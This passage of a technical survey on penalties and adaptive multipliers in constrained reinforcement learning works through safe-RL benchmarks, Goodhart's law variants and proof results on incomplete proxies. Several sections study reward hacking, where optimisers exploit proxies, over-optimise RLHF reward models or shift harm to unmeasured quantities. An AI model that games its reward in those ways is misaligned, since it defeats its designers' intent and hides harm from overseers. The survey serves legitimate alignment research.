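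Their remedy is to penalise the average of max(0, cost), so that safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones. After they trained Alpaca-7B this way, their automated cost model rated 96% of its answers safe, against 91% for SafeRLHF, an existing method that limits the average cost. When GPT-4 judged answers to a largely different set of prompts, the figures were 72% and 51%. Applying max(0, cost) to each answer may not account for the whole difference, because the methods also differ in their multipliers, which can only rise during training in theirs but can fall in SafeRLHF.

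Tetteh and Fleming measured the cost of the worst episodes under five standard algorithms that limit average cost. On three simulated navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on their overall average, which is the looser standard they were trained to meet. Low-cost episodes most clearly offset high-cost ones under one algorithm, whose mean cost on one task was 19, within the limit of 25, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

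Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger constraints on that task, some aimed directly at the worst episodes, but none solved the problem. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. But on simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst tenth within the limit and kept reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control its worst episodes only where many episodes are both safe and rewarding.

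Violations can also cancel over the course of training. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues object that earlier guarantees for these algorithms let over-strict compliance in one training episode make up for a violation in another, which they do not consider safe in practice. For example, a drone could offset leaving its permitted track in one episode by flying too cautiously in the next. They prove that the sum of their own algorithm's violations, with no credit for caution, grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the same stricter sum. Each term is still the expected violation of that episode's policy, so lucky and unlucky runs of a single policy still cancel.

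### Matching the check to the harm

The right level for the check depends on whether a good result elsewhere really makes up for the harm. A company that pays one energy bill for a thousand buildings can offset a wasteful building with a frugal one. A patient usually cannot benefit from another patient's good outcome. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes this point about medical treatment, where each patient gets only one episode.

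| Where the hinge applies | Penalty | Harm it suits | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | Average of Σ max(0, excess in one step) | Immediate damage, such as a collision or a single toxic dose | Many steps within the limit that add up to serious harm |
| Each episode | Average of max(0, excess in one episode) | Harm that builds up in one case, such as a patient's total radiation dose | Brief spikes within an acceptable total |
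| The average | max(0, average excess) | Harm that pools across cases, such as an energy bill | A few terrible episodes offset by good ones |

One problem may need the condition checked at several levels. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) simulates a month in which three workers share three tasks with different toxic exposures. A large dose in one day causes acute harm, while smaller doses cause harm as they add up over a month or years. When the software scored each month's total, it rotated the workers and kept everyone near the monthly threshold, but some daily doses were too high. When it scored each day separately, it mostly left workers on the tasks that matched their skills. When it scored the long-run average, it protected the two more experienced workers at the third's expense.

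Combining all three scores made the sacrifice worse. This may be partly because the scoring curve flattens at high doses. The least experienced worker would absorb about 1,680 units in a month on the most toxic task, against a threshold of 400, and at that level further exposure barely changes the score. The curve therefore has the same weakness as a fixed fine. A separate hinge penalty for each worker and timescale would keep growing as the dose rose.

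A per-episode limit also requires the agent to know how much of its allowance is left. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show this with an agent that can go left, which brings reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If no episode may exceed four units, the best policy is to go left four times and then right. An agent that sees only its current position cannot count the damage it has already done, so its only safe policy is to go right immediately. If the four-unit limit applied to average damage instead, this agent could go left with a probability of 80% each time. Its damage would average four units, but about a third of episodes would exceed the limit. Castellano and colleagues solve the problem by adding the remaining allowance to what the agent observes.

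### Limits at every moment

A robot can meet a minimum average speed by alternating between sprinting and standing still. To prevent this, Bohez and colleagues replace the single limit with one for every state the robot visits, each with its own multiplier. There are too many states to list, so a neural network estimates the multiplier from the state. This assumes that similar states need similar multipliers.

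Bohez and colleagues compared a single multiplier with state-dependent multipliers on a walking robot that had to use little power while keeping to at least 0.5 metres per second. With a single multiplier, training swung between policies that were too slow and policies that were too fast and used more power, though it eventually settled. With state-dependent multipliers, the robot stayed closer to the target throughout and used slightly less power. The limit applies to the speed predicted from each state onwards, weighted towards the near future, so the robot can still briefly fall below it. A fixed limit may also be impossible to meet in some states. For example, a pendulum that starts hanging down cannot count as upright until it has swung up. Bohez and colleagues note that the limit can vary with the state.

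Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single multiplier tends to make an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. But a network that sets a multiplier for each state can be unstable. The multipliers lag behind changes in the policy, and the network can spread a high penalty from a hazard to safe states nearby, or lose the penalty for a state that is still dangerous. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty that responds to violations immediately, and train the network towards a calculated target for each state. Their proof that this converges assumes that returns diminish and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly.

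### Choosing a baseline

Using performance before training as the baseline protects what users already have, but gives the learner no reason to fix a poor starting level. It also preserves any error in the original measurement. If the company measured lateness in an unusually bad month and recorded 5% instead of 4%, the scheduler can let lateness rise a percentage point above its usual level without penalty.

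The company should measure the baseline once and freeze it. Suppose it instead resets the baseline every month to the previous month's average, with a tolerance of 0.5 points. The scheduler can then add half a point of lateness each month and, after six months, reach x = 3, the level it would choose if there were no penalty, without incurring one. Removing the tolerance does not fully solve this. If the scheduler plans across months, it can jump straight to x = 3, incur a penalty of 21 in the first month only and gain 9 every month, which puts it ahead by the third month. A learner that controls deliveries while the company measures the baseline can also gain by delivering late on purpose to raise it. The baseline should therefore come from data that the learner cannot influence.

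A fixed target, such as a contractual standard, is harder to manipulate, but if current performance is better than the target, the learner will let performance fall to it. With a contract that allows 6% late deliveries, the scheduler goes from 4% to 6% and gains 8 points of efficiency. A target stricter than current performance creates a penalty from the start. If the contract allows only 3%, the shadow price at the limit is 8, so a multiplier of 7 only brings late deliveries down to 3.5%. Bohez and colleagues face a harder version of this problem because their robot can't walk before training. The multiplier can become very large before the robot meets the target, which can destabilise training, so they rescale the objective to keep it bounded.

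Using the best level so far as the baseline preserves lucky results as well as real improvements. With daily swings of 2 points, the first good day sets a record 2 points better than the scheduler's true level. At a multiplier of 7, the penalty for its usual performance then averages 14 points a day, and any multiplier above 12 makes it sacrifice efficiency to pursue the record. A learner that plans ahead also has a reason to avoid improving, because each new record makes later penalties more likely. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Using averages over long periods reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove that incentive.

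A baseline can also be a whole pattern of behaviour. Wolf and colleagues allow a limit on how far a policy departs from an expert's policy or an earlier one. This limit restricts improvements as well as losses, and a baseline defined by what would have happened if the agent had done nothing can have a similar effect.

### Units, scaling and a routine

How large a multiplier needs to be depends on its units and on the scale of the primary objective. If the company records lateness as a fraction instead of in percentage points, a multiplier of 7 has to become 700 to have the same effect. Tetteh and Fleming used multipliers of 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation and 20 to 30 for running, with the same cost limit of 25, because rewards were in the tens for navigation and in the thousands for running.

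A designer with several secondary measures can make their multipliers comparable by dividing each measure's excess by a *scale*, an amount of worsening chosen to be about equally serious across measures. Ordinary day-to-day variation is a convenient scale, but if the software keeps recalculating it, a learner could shrink the penalty by making the measure more erratic. Rescaling rewards within groups of a language model's answers can also change the weights the designer intended.

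Each measure also needs its own hinge. *SafeOR-Gym*, a set of simulated planning problems by Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), combines several kinds of violation into one cost. In its inventory problem, these include orders above capacity, stock outside its permitted range and excessive backlogs. A single limit on such a total allows more excess stock when backlogs are small. If the measures can also improve, adding them before applying the hinge lets an improvement in one cancel a decline in another. For example, lateness that is 2 units worse and complaints that are 2 units better add up to zero.

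A per-step penalty summed over an episode grows with the episode's length, so an agent may reduce it by ending the episode early. Averaging over steps removes that incentive but dilutes a single serious violation in a long episode. Mertens and colleagues chose the average, dividing their daily score by 30 to give it the same range as the monthly score.

The following routine computes the cost of one episode. For each measure, `sign` is +1 if higher values are worse and −1 if lower values are worse.

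```
function episode_cost(primary_cost, episode, measures):
    total = primary_cost
    for m in measures:
        if m.level == "step":
            values = m.value_at_each_step(episode)
        else:
            values = [m.value_for_whole(episode)]
        penalty = 0
        for v in values:
            worsening = m.sign * (v - m.baseline)
            excess = max(0, worsening - m.tolerance)
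            penalty = penalty + excess / m.scale
        total = total + m.multiplier * penalty / length(values)
    return total
```

With a scale of 1, the earlier example day, with 5.2% late deliveries, still adds a penalty of 4.9. If customer satisfaction also falls from 8.0 to 7.4, with a tolerance of 0.1, a scale of 0.5 and a multiplier of 3, that adds another 3, so the day's cost is the primary cost plus 7.9. The routine reads the baselines and scales but never updates them.

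One episode does not contain enough information to check a limit on the average. The program has to average the worsening over a batch of episodes, apply the hinge once to the result, and add the penalty to the batch's average primary cost.

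## What theory says about proxies, limits and unmeasured objectives

A conditional penalty protects only the measures the designer lists. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which, under fairly ordinary assumptions, an optimiser that ignores part of what people care about ends up doing more harm than good if it runs for long enough.

### The incomplete-proxy theorem

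In the model, people's true utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the resources run out, raising one means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the others. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can be.

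If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Reaching a floor may be harmless, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove how bad the outcome can get. For any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes utility to that level or below if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or needs more and more resources. Second, at least one ignored attribute must have a low enough floor. The result holds for any optimisation algorithm and any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute.

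Their example is a system that recommends online content. True utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so an early check would show an improvement. The total then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start.

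Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot holds every ignored attribute constant, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. A conditional penalty on every ignored attribute, with no tolerance and large enough multipliers, gives the same protection and also allows those attributes to improve. The table applies such penalties to the recommender.

| Limits in force | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
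|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity at least 7 | 5.05 | 7 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Even one limit helps here, though well-being still falls to zero. Protecting both attributes at their starting levels prevents any loss but leaves no resources for a gain. Limits of 5 give the best possible result, but a designer would need to have solved the problem already to know to choose 5.

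Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between revisions, a proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most guarantees some improvement. For conditional penalties, this is an argument for regularly reviewing which measures have limits, as well as the size of the multipliers.

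*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers proxies that leave no attribute out and rise with each one, but trade them off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy can still lead to catastrophe if a terrible state is the single best one under some function that rises with every attribute. Limits on each attribute could rule out such states, provided somebody can measure every attribute.

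### A third quantity in the delivery schedule

In the recommender, limiting diversity did well-being no harm, because well-being was heading for its floor anyway. A limit can also make an unmeasured quantity worse. Suppose the delivery scheduler can plan routes so tight that drivers have to speed. Let y be the amount of speeding, in units that each save as much time as one percentage point of lateness. Each unit also burns extra fuel, which costs 1 point of efficiency. The primary gain is then

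6(x + y) − (x + y)² − y

With no penalty, the scheduler gains more from lateness than from speeding, so it chooses x = 3 and y = 0 and gains 9 points. A hinge penalty on lateness with a multiplier of 7 brings x to zero. The scheduler then maximises 5y − y², so it chooses y = 2.5 and gains 6.25 points. The late-delivery rate is now exactly where the company wants it, but speeding has risen from zero to 2.5 units.

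Whether the penalty leaves the company better off depends on how harmful speeding is. Suppose each point of lateness really does 6 points of harm and each unit of speeding does 8. The net result is 9 − 18 = −9 without the penalty and 6.25 − 20 = −13.75 with it, which is worse. If a unit of speeding did only 2 points of harm, the penalty would raise the net result from −9 to +1.25. The penalty helps only if a unit of speeding does less than 6.1 points of harm.

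The option to speed also cuts the shadow price of the lateness limit from 6 to 1, because the scheduler can now save time by speeding instead of running late. A multiplier of 2 would now hold lateness at zero. A surprisingly low shadow price makes a limit easy to enforce, but it can also mean that the optimiser has found a substitute for breaking it.

Limiting one behaviour increases another only when the two are substitutes. If the gains from lateness and speeding simply added up, a limit on one would leave the other unchanged. If speeding was useful only on schedules that were already running late, limiting lateness would reduce speeding too.

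Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this model to AI systems trained with a reward model, and argues that the problem grows as the systems gain tools. The paper assumes, without measuring it, that the number of ways for quality to suffer grows with the number of combinations of tools. The designer's checks grow at most in proportion to the number of tools, so the share of those ways that the checks cover falls towards zero.

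### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and its target. In its basic model, a regulator permits only states where the proxy reaches a threshold. A limit therefore also applies optimisation pressure, and the proxy used in a conditional penalty can fail in the same ways as one used in a reward.

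*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Choosing options that measure well also selects for errors that flatter them. If true values and errors are independent and follow normal distributions, then

expected true distance from the mean = measured distance × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

When the two variances are equal, the ratio is one half, so an option that measures 10 points above the mean is expected to be only 5 points above it. Suppose the schedules would worsen lateness by 4 points on average, and that true differences and measurement errors have equal variance. A schedule with no measured worsening measures 4 points better than average but is expected to be only 2 points better, so its expected worsening is 2 points. The conditional penalty would not apply to it. The company would have to require a measured improvement of 4 points to expect no true worsening.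 Averaging four independent measurements of each schedule would raise the ratio to 0.8, and a schedule whose average showed no worsening would then have an expected worsening of 0.8 points.

A conditional penalty does not correct this kind of error, and a penalty on a noisy measure gives the optimiser a second set of errors to select for. But the error is straightforward to correct when the size of the noise is known. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule. The formula above comes from that rule.

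That optimism depends on very large errors being rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage depends on how common such errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and find that long-tailed errors make the law more likely to hold. Under the normal distribution, half of a large measured gain is still real. With a long enough tail, an extreme score may be almost entirely error, and capping the score does more good than penalising some other measure.

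*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which people observed the relationship between proxy and target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that underestimate wind speed above the level they were designed for. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation produces outputs unlike those the evaluator was trained on, and how superficial signs of quality then dominate the score. A conditional penalty can help a great deal if it keeps the system within the observed range. The designer has to know where that range ends and limit the right measures, since a schedule can have a normal late-delivery rate and still be unlike anything the company has tried.

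*Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the proxy by a route that does not improve the target, as when a teacher alters test scores without improving learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that a reward model may learn to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long, so that optimisation produces length without information. A penalty on excessive length would block that route. But if the optimiser can alter the penalised measure directly, the penalty creates another proxy to game. The company's penalty on lateness, for example, gave the scheduler a new incentive to move the promised delivery times.

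*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. In the story behind the term "cobra effect", the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. People can also game a conditional penalty on their results, but they have less incentive to do so than with a bounty, because falsifying more records gains them nothing once they meet the limit, while a breeder earns more with every cobra.

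*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of the damage an unlimited bonus can do. An agent can either go on to its real goal or stay in an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching that goal. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the intermediate state, the highest-scoring policy may be to stay there. A conditional penalty gives no bonus, but avoiding it can still become an end in itself, as with the self-driving car that scores best by staying parked.

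### Can a penalty make a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict test for a safe proxy. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of one reward function under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

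Two reward functions are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The same holds when the agent is restricted to policies that score close to the maximum. But if the set of policies is finite, there are always unhackable pairs that rank policies differently and in which neither function is constant.

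Skalse and colleagues mention constrained reinforcement learning as an alternative to maximising a reward. They do not analyse penalties, but their theorem is largely enough to determine whether penalties prevent hacking. A per-step penalty is part of the reward function, so the penalised total is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. A hinge penalty on an average is not a reward function in this sense, but it is zero for every policy strictly within the limit, so the optimiser ranks those policies by the primary reward alone. If any such policies exist, small changes to their action probabilities keep them within the limit, so the set is large enough for the theorem to apply. If the primary and true rewards were hackable without the penalty, they are still hackable within the limit.

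Skalse and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot shows how a penalty can work for fixed plans but fail when the robot can choose at random. The owner values each of three clean rooms at 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic. This pair of rewards is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. A penalty of 7 points for each of the bedroom and kitchen that stays dirty removes every such reversal among the eight fixed plans for which rooms to clean. Random choice brings the problem back. Cleaning only the bedroom scores −7 and has a true value of 1, while always cleaning the attic, and the bedroom half the time, scores −9.5 on average and has a true value of 1.5. The worse policy therefore gets the higher penalised score. A penalty of exactly 1 point per room would remove the problem, but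 only because the penalised score would then rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because a single reversal makes a pair hackable even if no optimiser would ever come across it. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than that base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

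The comparison with a base policy is closer to what the designer of a conditional penalty wants to know. Suppose today's delivery schedule is the base, with a value of zero. Without a penalty, the scheduler does worse than the base, at −9. The penalty on lateness fixes this if speeding does 2 points of harm per unit, but not if it does 8.

### Limits on over-optimised reward models

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means restricting the available policies or limiting optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, made an early attempt to do this with limits. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to score highly with a *reward model*, a program that stands in for human judgement of a text. Earlier work had found that, past a certain point,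 text gets worse as its reward-model score rises.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward model scored how closely the wording matched a person's actual reply, and the other scored whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true objective was the average of six other automatic measures of wording and variety. They chose these measures because over-optimisation occurs with them, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test a remedy for over-optimisation but gives little evidence of how common the problem is.

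When they trained the model on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the turning point a *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination differed from the two separate turning points, so they fitted a surface to the results and set the limits at its peak, 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent. They then compared three main ways of using these limits, all with adaptive multipliers, which training raises or lowers depending on whether a limit holds:

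- Floors keep the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while both rewards reach at least their proxy points.
- Ceilings maximise the weighted sum of the rewards while neither exceeds its proxy point.
- Exact targets keep the model close to the original while both rewards sit at their proxy points.

Floors and exact targets both beat ordinary training with carefully tuned fixed weights, and exact targets did slightly better than floors by the end. Ceilings did less well, although they are the most direct way to penalise over-optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to instability, because the optimiser was maximising the same scores that the ceilings held down. In the two more successful methods, the primary objective was to stay close to the original model, so nothing rewarded raising the scores further once they reached their limits. Much of the benefit may come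 from that change of primary objective rather than from the limits.

The limits also had to be placed accurately, since setting them 10% below or above the proxy points gave worse results. When training lasted three times as long, exact targets held up better than fixed weights, though one of the three runs became unstable after about twice the usual time. Finding the proxy points took ten training runs and repeated access to the evaluation score. A variant that searched for them within a single run also did well but still needed that access. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they considered requires some access to the true objective. A 2026 retest is discussed later, with the language-model experiments.

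The standard guarantee for their method covers only the average of the policies during training, and the final policy may be quite different. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for RLHF with minimum levels for some rewards. Those minimums still apply to learned rewards, so a final policy that meets all of them can be poor if the reward models are wrong.

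### Do limits restrain over-optimisation or only move it?

The best argument that limits restrain an optimiser is that it uses the most rewarding shortcut first, so each limit leaves it with less to gain. Limiting lateness cut the scheduler's gain from 9 points to 6.25. Suppose the company limits speeding too, and the next substitute is skipping van maintenance, which lowers efficiency by 3 points per unit. The scheduler then uses 1.5 units of it and gains only 2.25 points. A substitute that lowers efficiency by 6 points or more per unit is not worth using. An incomplete list of limits can be enough if it covers every shortcut that falls below that threshold.

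*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives more general support for constraining an agent's capabilities. Under a mild condition, some proxy improves on present performance if those capabilities are constrained enough, however little information the designer gives about the true reward. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

The same paper also gives the best argument against relying on such limits. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the designer has specified an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, and a few more limits would supply far less than that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem likewise applies even if only one attribute is neglected, provided its minimum value is low enough. Each limit reduces the optimiser's gain but can increase the harm, as when the scheduler switched from lateness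 to speeding.

The disagreement is about whether a designer can list and limit enough measures to leave the optimiser no easy, harmful and unmeasured substitutes. This may well be possible for a program that only assigns parcels to vans, but it seems unlikely for a capable agent with many tools. Limits on that agent's named measures will probably shift much of the harm to things the designer doesn't measure.

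A designer can also reduce the pressure on everything at once. If the company gives the scheduler no credit for efficiency gains beyond 2 points, and still penalises lateness, the scheduler needs only 0.44 units of speeding instead of 2.5, even though nobody measures speeding. Keeping behaviour close to a familiar pattern, as Moskovitz and colleagues did, works in a similar way, but its effect depends on what is constrained. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a constraint guarantees something only about the quantity it controls. A penalty on how far a model's output probabilities have shifted limits its behaviour directly, but a cap on the number of edits to a prompt does not, because a small edit can change behaviour a great deal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a set of plausible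 rewards, which guards against more kinds of error than a single proxy but still assumes that the set is well chosen.

None of these methods shows whether harm has moved. The company can check only with evidence that isn't used in the scheduler's reward. If speeding fines rise in the months after the lateness penalty takes effect, the penalty has probably moved the harm onto the roads.

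## Experiments with simulated control tasks: fixed penalties against adaptive multipliers

The formulas for choosing a multiplier assume an optimiser that always finds the best plan, but a learning robot performs badly at first, improves gradually and estimates its costs from noisy samples. Researchers therefore test penalties in physics simulators, where a robot can practise for millions of steps without breaking anything.

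### The standard test

Much of this work uses Safety Gym, a set of tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, or its successor, Safety Gymnasium. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the set-up. A robot, which may be a simple point or a four-legged machine with 12 joints, moves around an arena for 1,000 steps. It earns a small reward for moving towards a goal and a large one for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. Touching a hazard adds to a separate cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot down. The simulator places the hazards at random, often on the direct route to the goal, so taking the route that earns reward fastest often adds to the cost.

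The limit applies to the average cost per episode and is often 25. Other tasks reward a robot for running and count a cost when it runs too fast. A method does well if it earns a high reward while keeping the average cost within the limit.

### Letting training set the multiplier

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, start with a multiplier of zero and adjust it during training. Each round has four steps:

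1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the program records its rewards and costs.
2. The program subtracts the multiplier times the cost from the reward at each step.
3. A neural network called the *critic* learns to predict the penalised total, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.
4. The program updates the multiplier:

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (average cost − limit))

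The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. It changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to respond.

With an adaptive multiplier, the objective at any moment is a weighted sum, because the program penalises all of the cost and not only the excess over the limit. The penalty is conditional only in the long run, because the multiplier falls to zero if the robot easily meets the limit. For the delivery scheduler, the weighted sum gives x = 0 only at a weight of exactly 6, and the multiplier update is a way to find that weight automatically.

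Tessler and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots that had to move forward while keeping their average motor torque below 25%. They compared it with fixed penalties on all torque, with weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The same weight affected the robots very differently. At 0.1, the four-legged Ant kept 77% of the reward it earned with no penalty and met the limit. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, also met the limit, but its reward fell from 2,990 to about zero. Swimmer lost over 80% of its reward and still exceeded the limit.

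With the adaptive multiplier, three of the six robots came in below the 25% torque limit and the other three used between 25.2% and 26.7%. HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque. Swimmer earned 72.7 at 24%, compared with 94.4 with no penalty. Walker2d met the limit and earned 3,364 without any penalty, but earned only 592 with the adaptive multiplier.

This is weaker evidence against fixed multipliers than it looks. The nonzero weights differed by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000, so a better weight could easily lie between them. The penalties were also all unconditional, whereas a hinge penalty on torque above the 25% limit would not have penalised Walker2d for torque within it.

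### Why an adaptive multiplier oscillates

The multiplier responds to past violations, so it lags behind the policy. Suppose the delivery scheduler starts with x and the multiplier both at zero. In each round, it changes x by a tenth of its total's current slope, which is 6 − 2x − multiplier. The company then adds half of the new x to the multiplier. The last column shows the same process with 3x added to the multiplier, so that part of the penalty responds to the current violation.

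| Round | Lateness x | Multiplier | Lateness x with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 3.07 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 6.28 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.01 | 7.12 | 0.30 |
| 20 | −0.30 | 6.55 | 0.16 |

Lateness peaks in round 5, when the multiplier is only about half the shadow price of 6. The multiplier peaks in round 15, when lateness is already back to zero, and the scheduler then becomes more punctual than it needs to be. A larger step size or a slower scheduler would make the swings worse.

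Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern from control engineering. The usual update is *integral control*, which responds to the accumulated error. A badly tuned integral controller typically swings a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks. Raising the step size reduced the swings, but beyond a point it also reduced the reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot couldn't learn steadily.

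They added a *proportional* term, which responds to the current violation like the extra 3x in the table, and a *derivative* term, which responds when the cost is rising. The proportional term damped most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high over a wide range of step sizes. The derivative term could prevent the initial overshoot. They also showed that multiplying all rewards by 10 changes training, because the right multiplier becomes 10 times as large. When they rescaled the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's, training was nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

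Even with damping, a multiplier that starts at zero can rise only when the limit is violated. In both runs of the scheduler, lateness above the limit, minus any shortfall in rounds below it, must total 12 percentage points before the accumulated part of the multiplier settles at 6. A fixed hinge with a multiplier of 7 would keep excess lateness at zero from the first round. The adaptive method does not require the designer to know the shadow price in advance, but the scheduler has to violate the limit while the multiplier adjusts to that price.

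### A fixed hinge on the average cost

Zhang and colleagues went back to a fixed multiplier in 2022. Their method, P3O, adds a hinge penalty on the estimated average cost to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that keeps each policy change small.

Small changes limit the error from judging a new policy by the old one's episodes. In full, the worst-case bound on that error is proportional to

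multiplier × number of limits × √(policy change)

where the last term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old one's. Cutting the policy change to a quarter halves the bound.

In one of the two main tests, a four-legged robot earned reward for running round a circle of radius 10, with a limit of 50 steps per episode outside a narrower safe zone. In the other, a point robot collected apples while avoiding bombs, with a limit of half a bomb per episode. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary adaptive multiplier; CPO, which looks for the best nearby policy that meets an approximation of the limit; and FOCOPS, which calculates an ideal policy and then trains the network to match it. They trained each method five times with different random seeds.

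| Method | Circle: reward | Circle: cost (limit 50) | Apples: reward | Apples: cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

P3O got the highest reward in both tasks. On the circle task, some of its lead probably comes from using nearly all of the permitted cost, while the adaptive multiplier used little more than half. A hinge penalty should behave this way, but it leaves little margin. On the apple task, P3O's average cost was slightly over the limit, though well within measurement uncertainty.

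### A correction that switches on during violations

*CSPO* combines the two approaches. It keeps an adaptive multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty on any excess over the limit. During a violation, the effective multiplier is

adaptive multiplier + α × violation / sensitivity²

*Sensitivity* is how strongly a small change to the policy's parameters changes the cost. α, between 0 and 1, is roughly the share of the violation that the correction is meant to remove in one step. The correction is smaller when sensitivity is high, to avoid overshooting, and zero when the cost is within the limit.

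The adaptive multiplier gradually removes the small violation that a quadratic penalty alone would leave, so the solutions are the same as under a hard limit, as the scheduler table shows. Adding 3x to the multiplier is the same as adding a quadratic penalty of 1.5x². Because x never falls below zero in the scheduler run, switching the penalty off inside the limit would change nothing.

The experiments cover four navigation tasks and five running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, 11 rival methods and five seeds. Besides reward and cost, they record:

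- violation frequency, the share of training rounds over the limit once the first 30% of training is over
- time to safety, the number of rounds from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit
- reward preservation, the reward after recovery divided by the reward when the violation began

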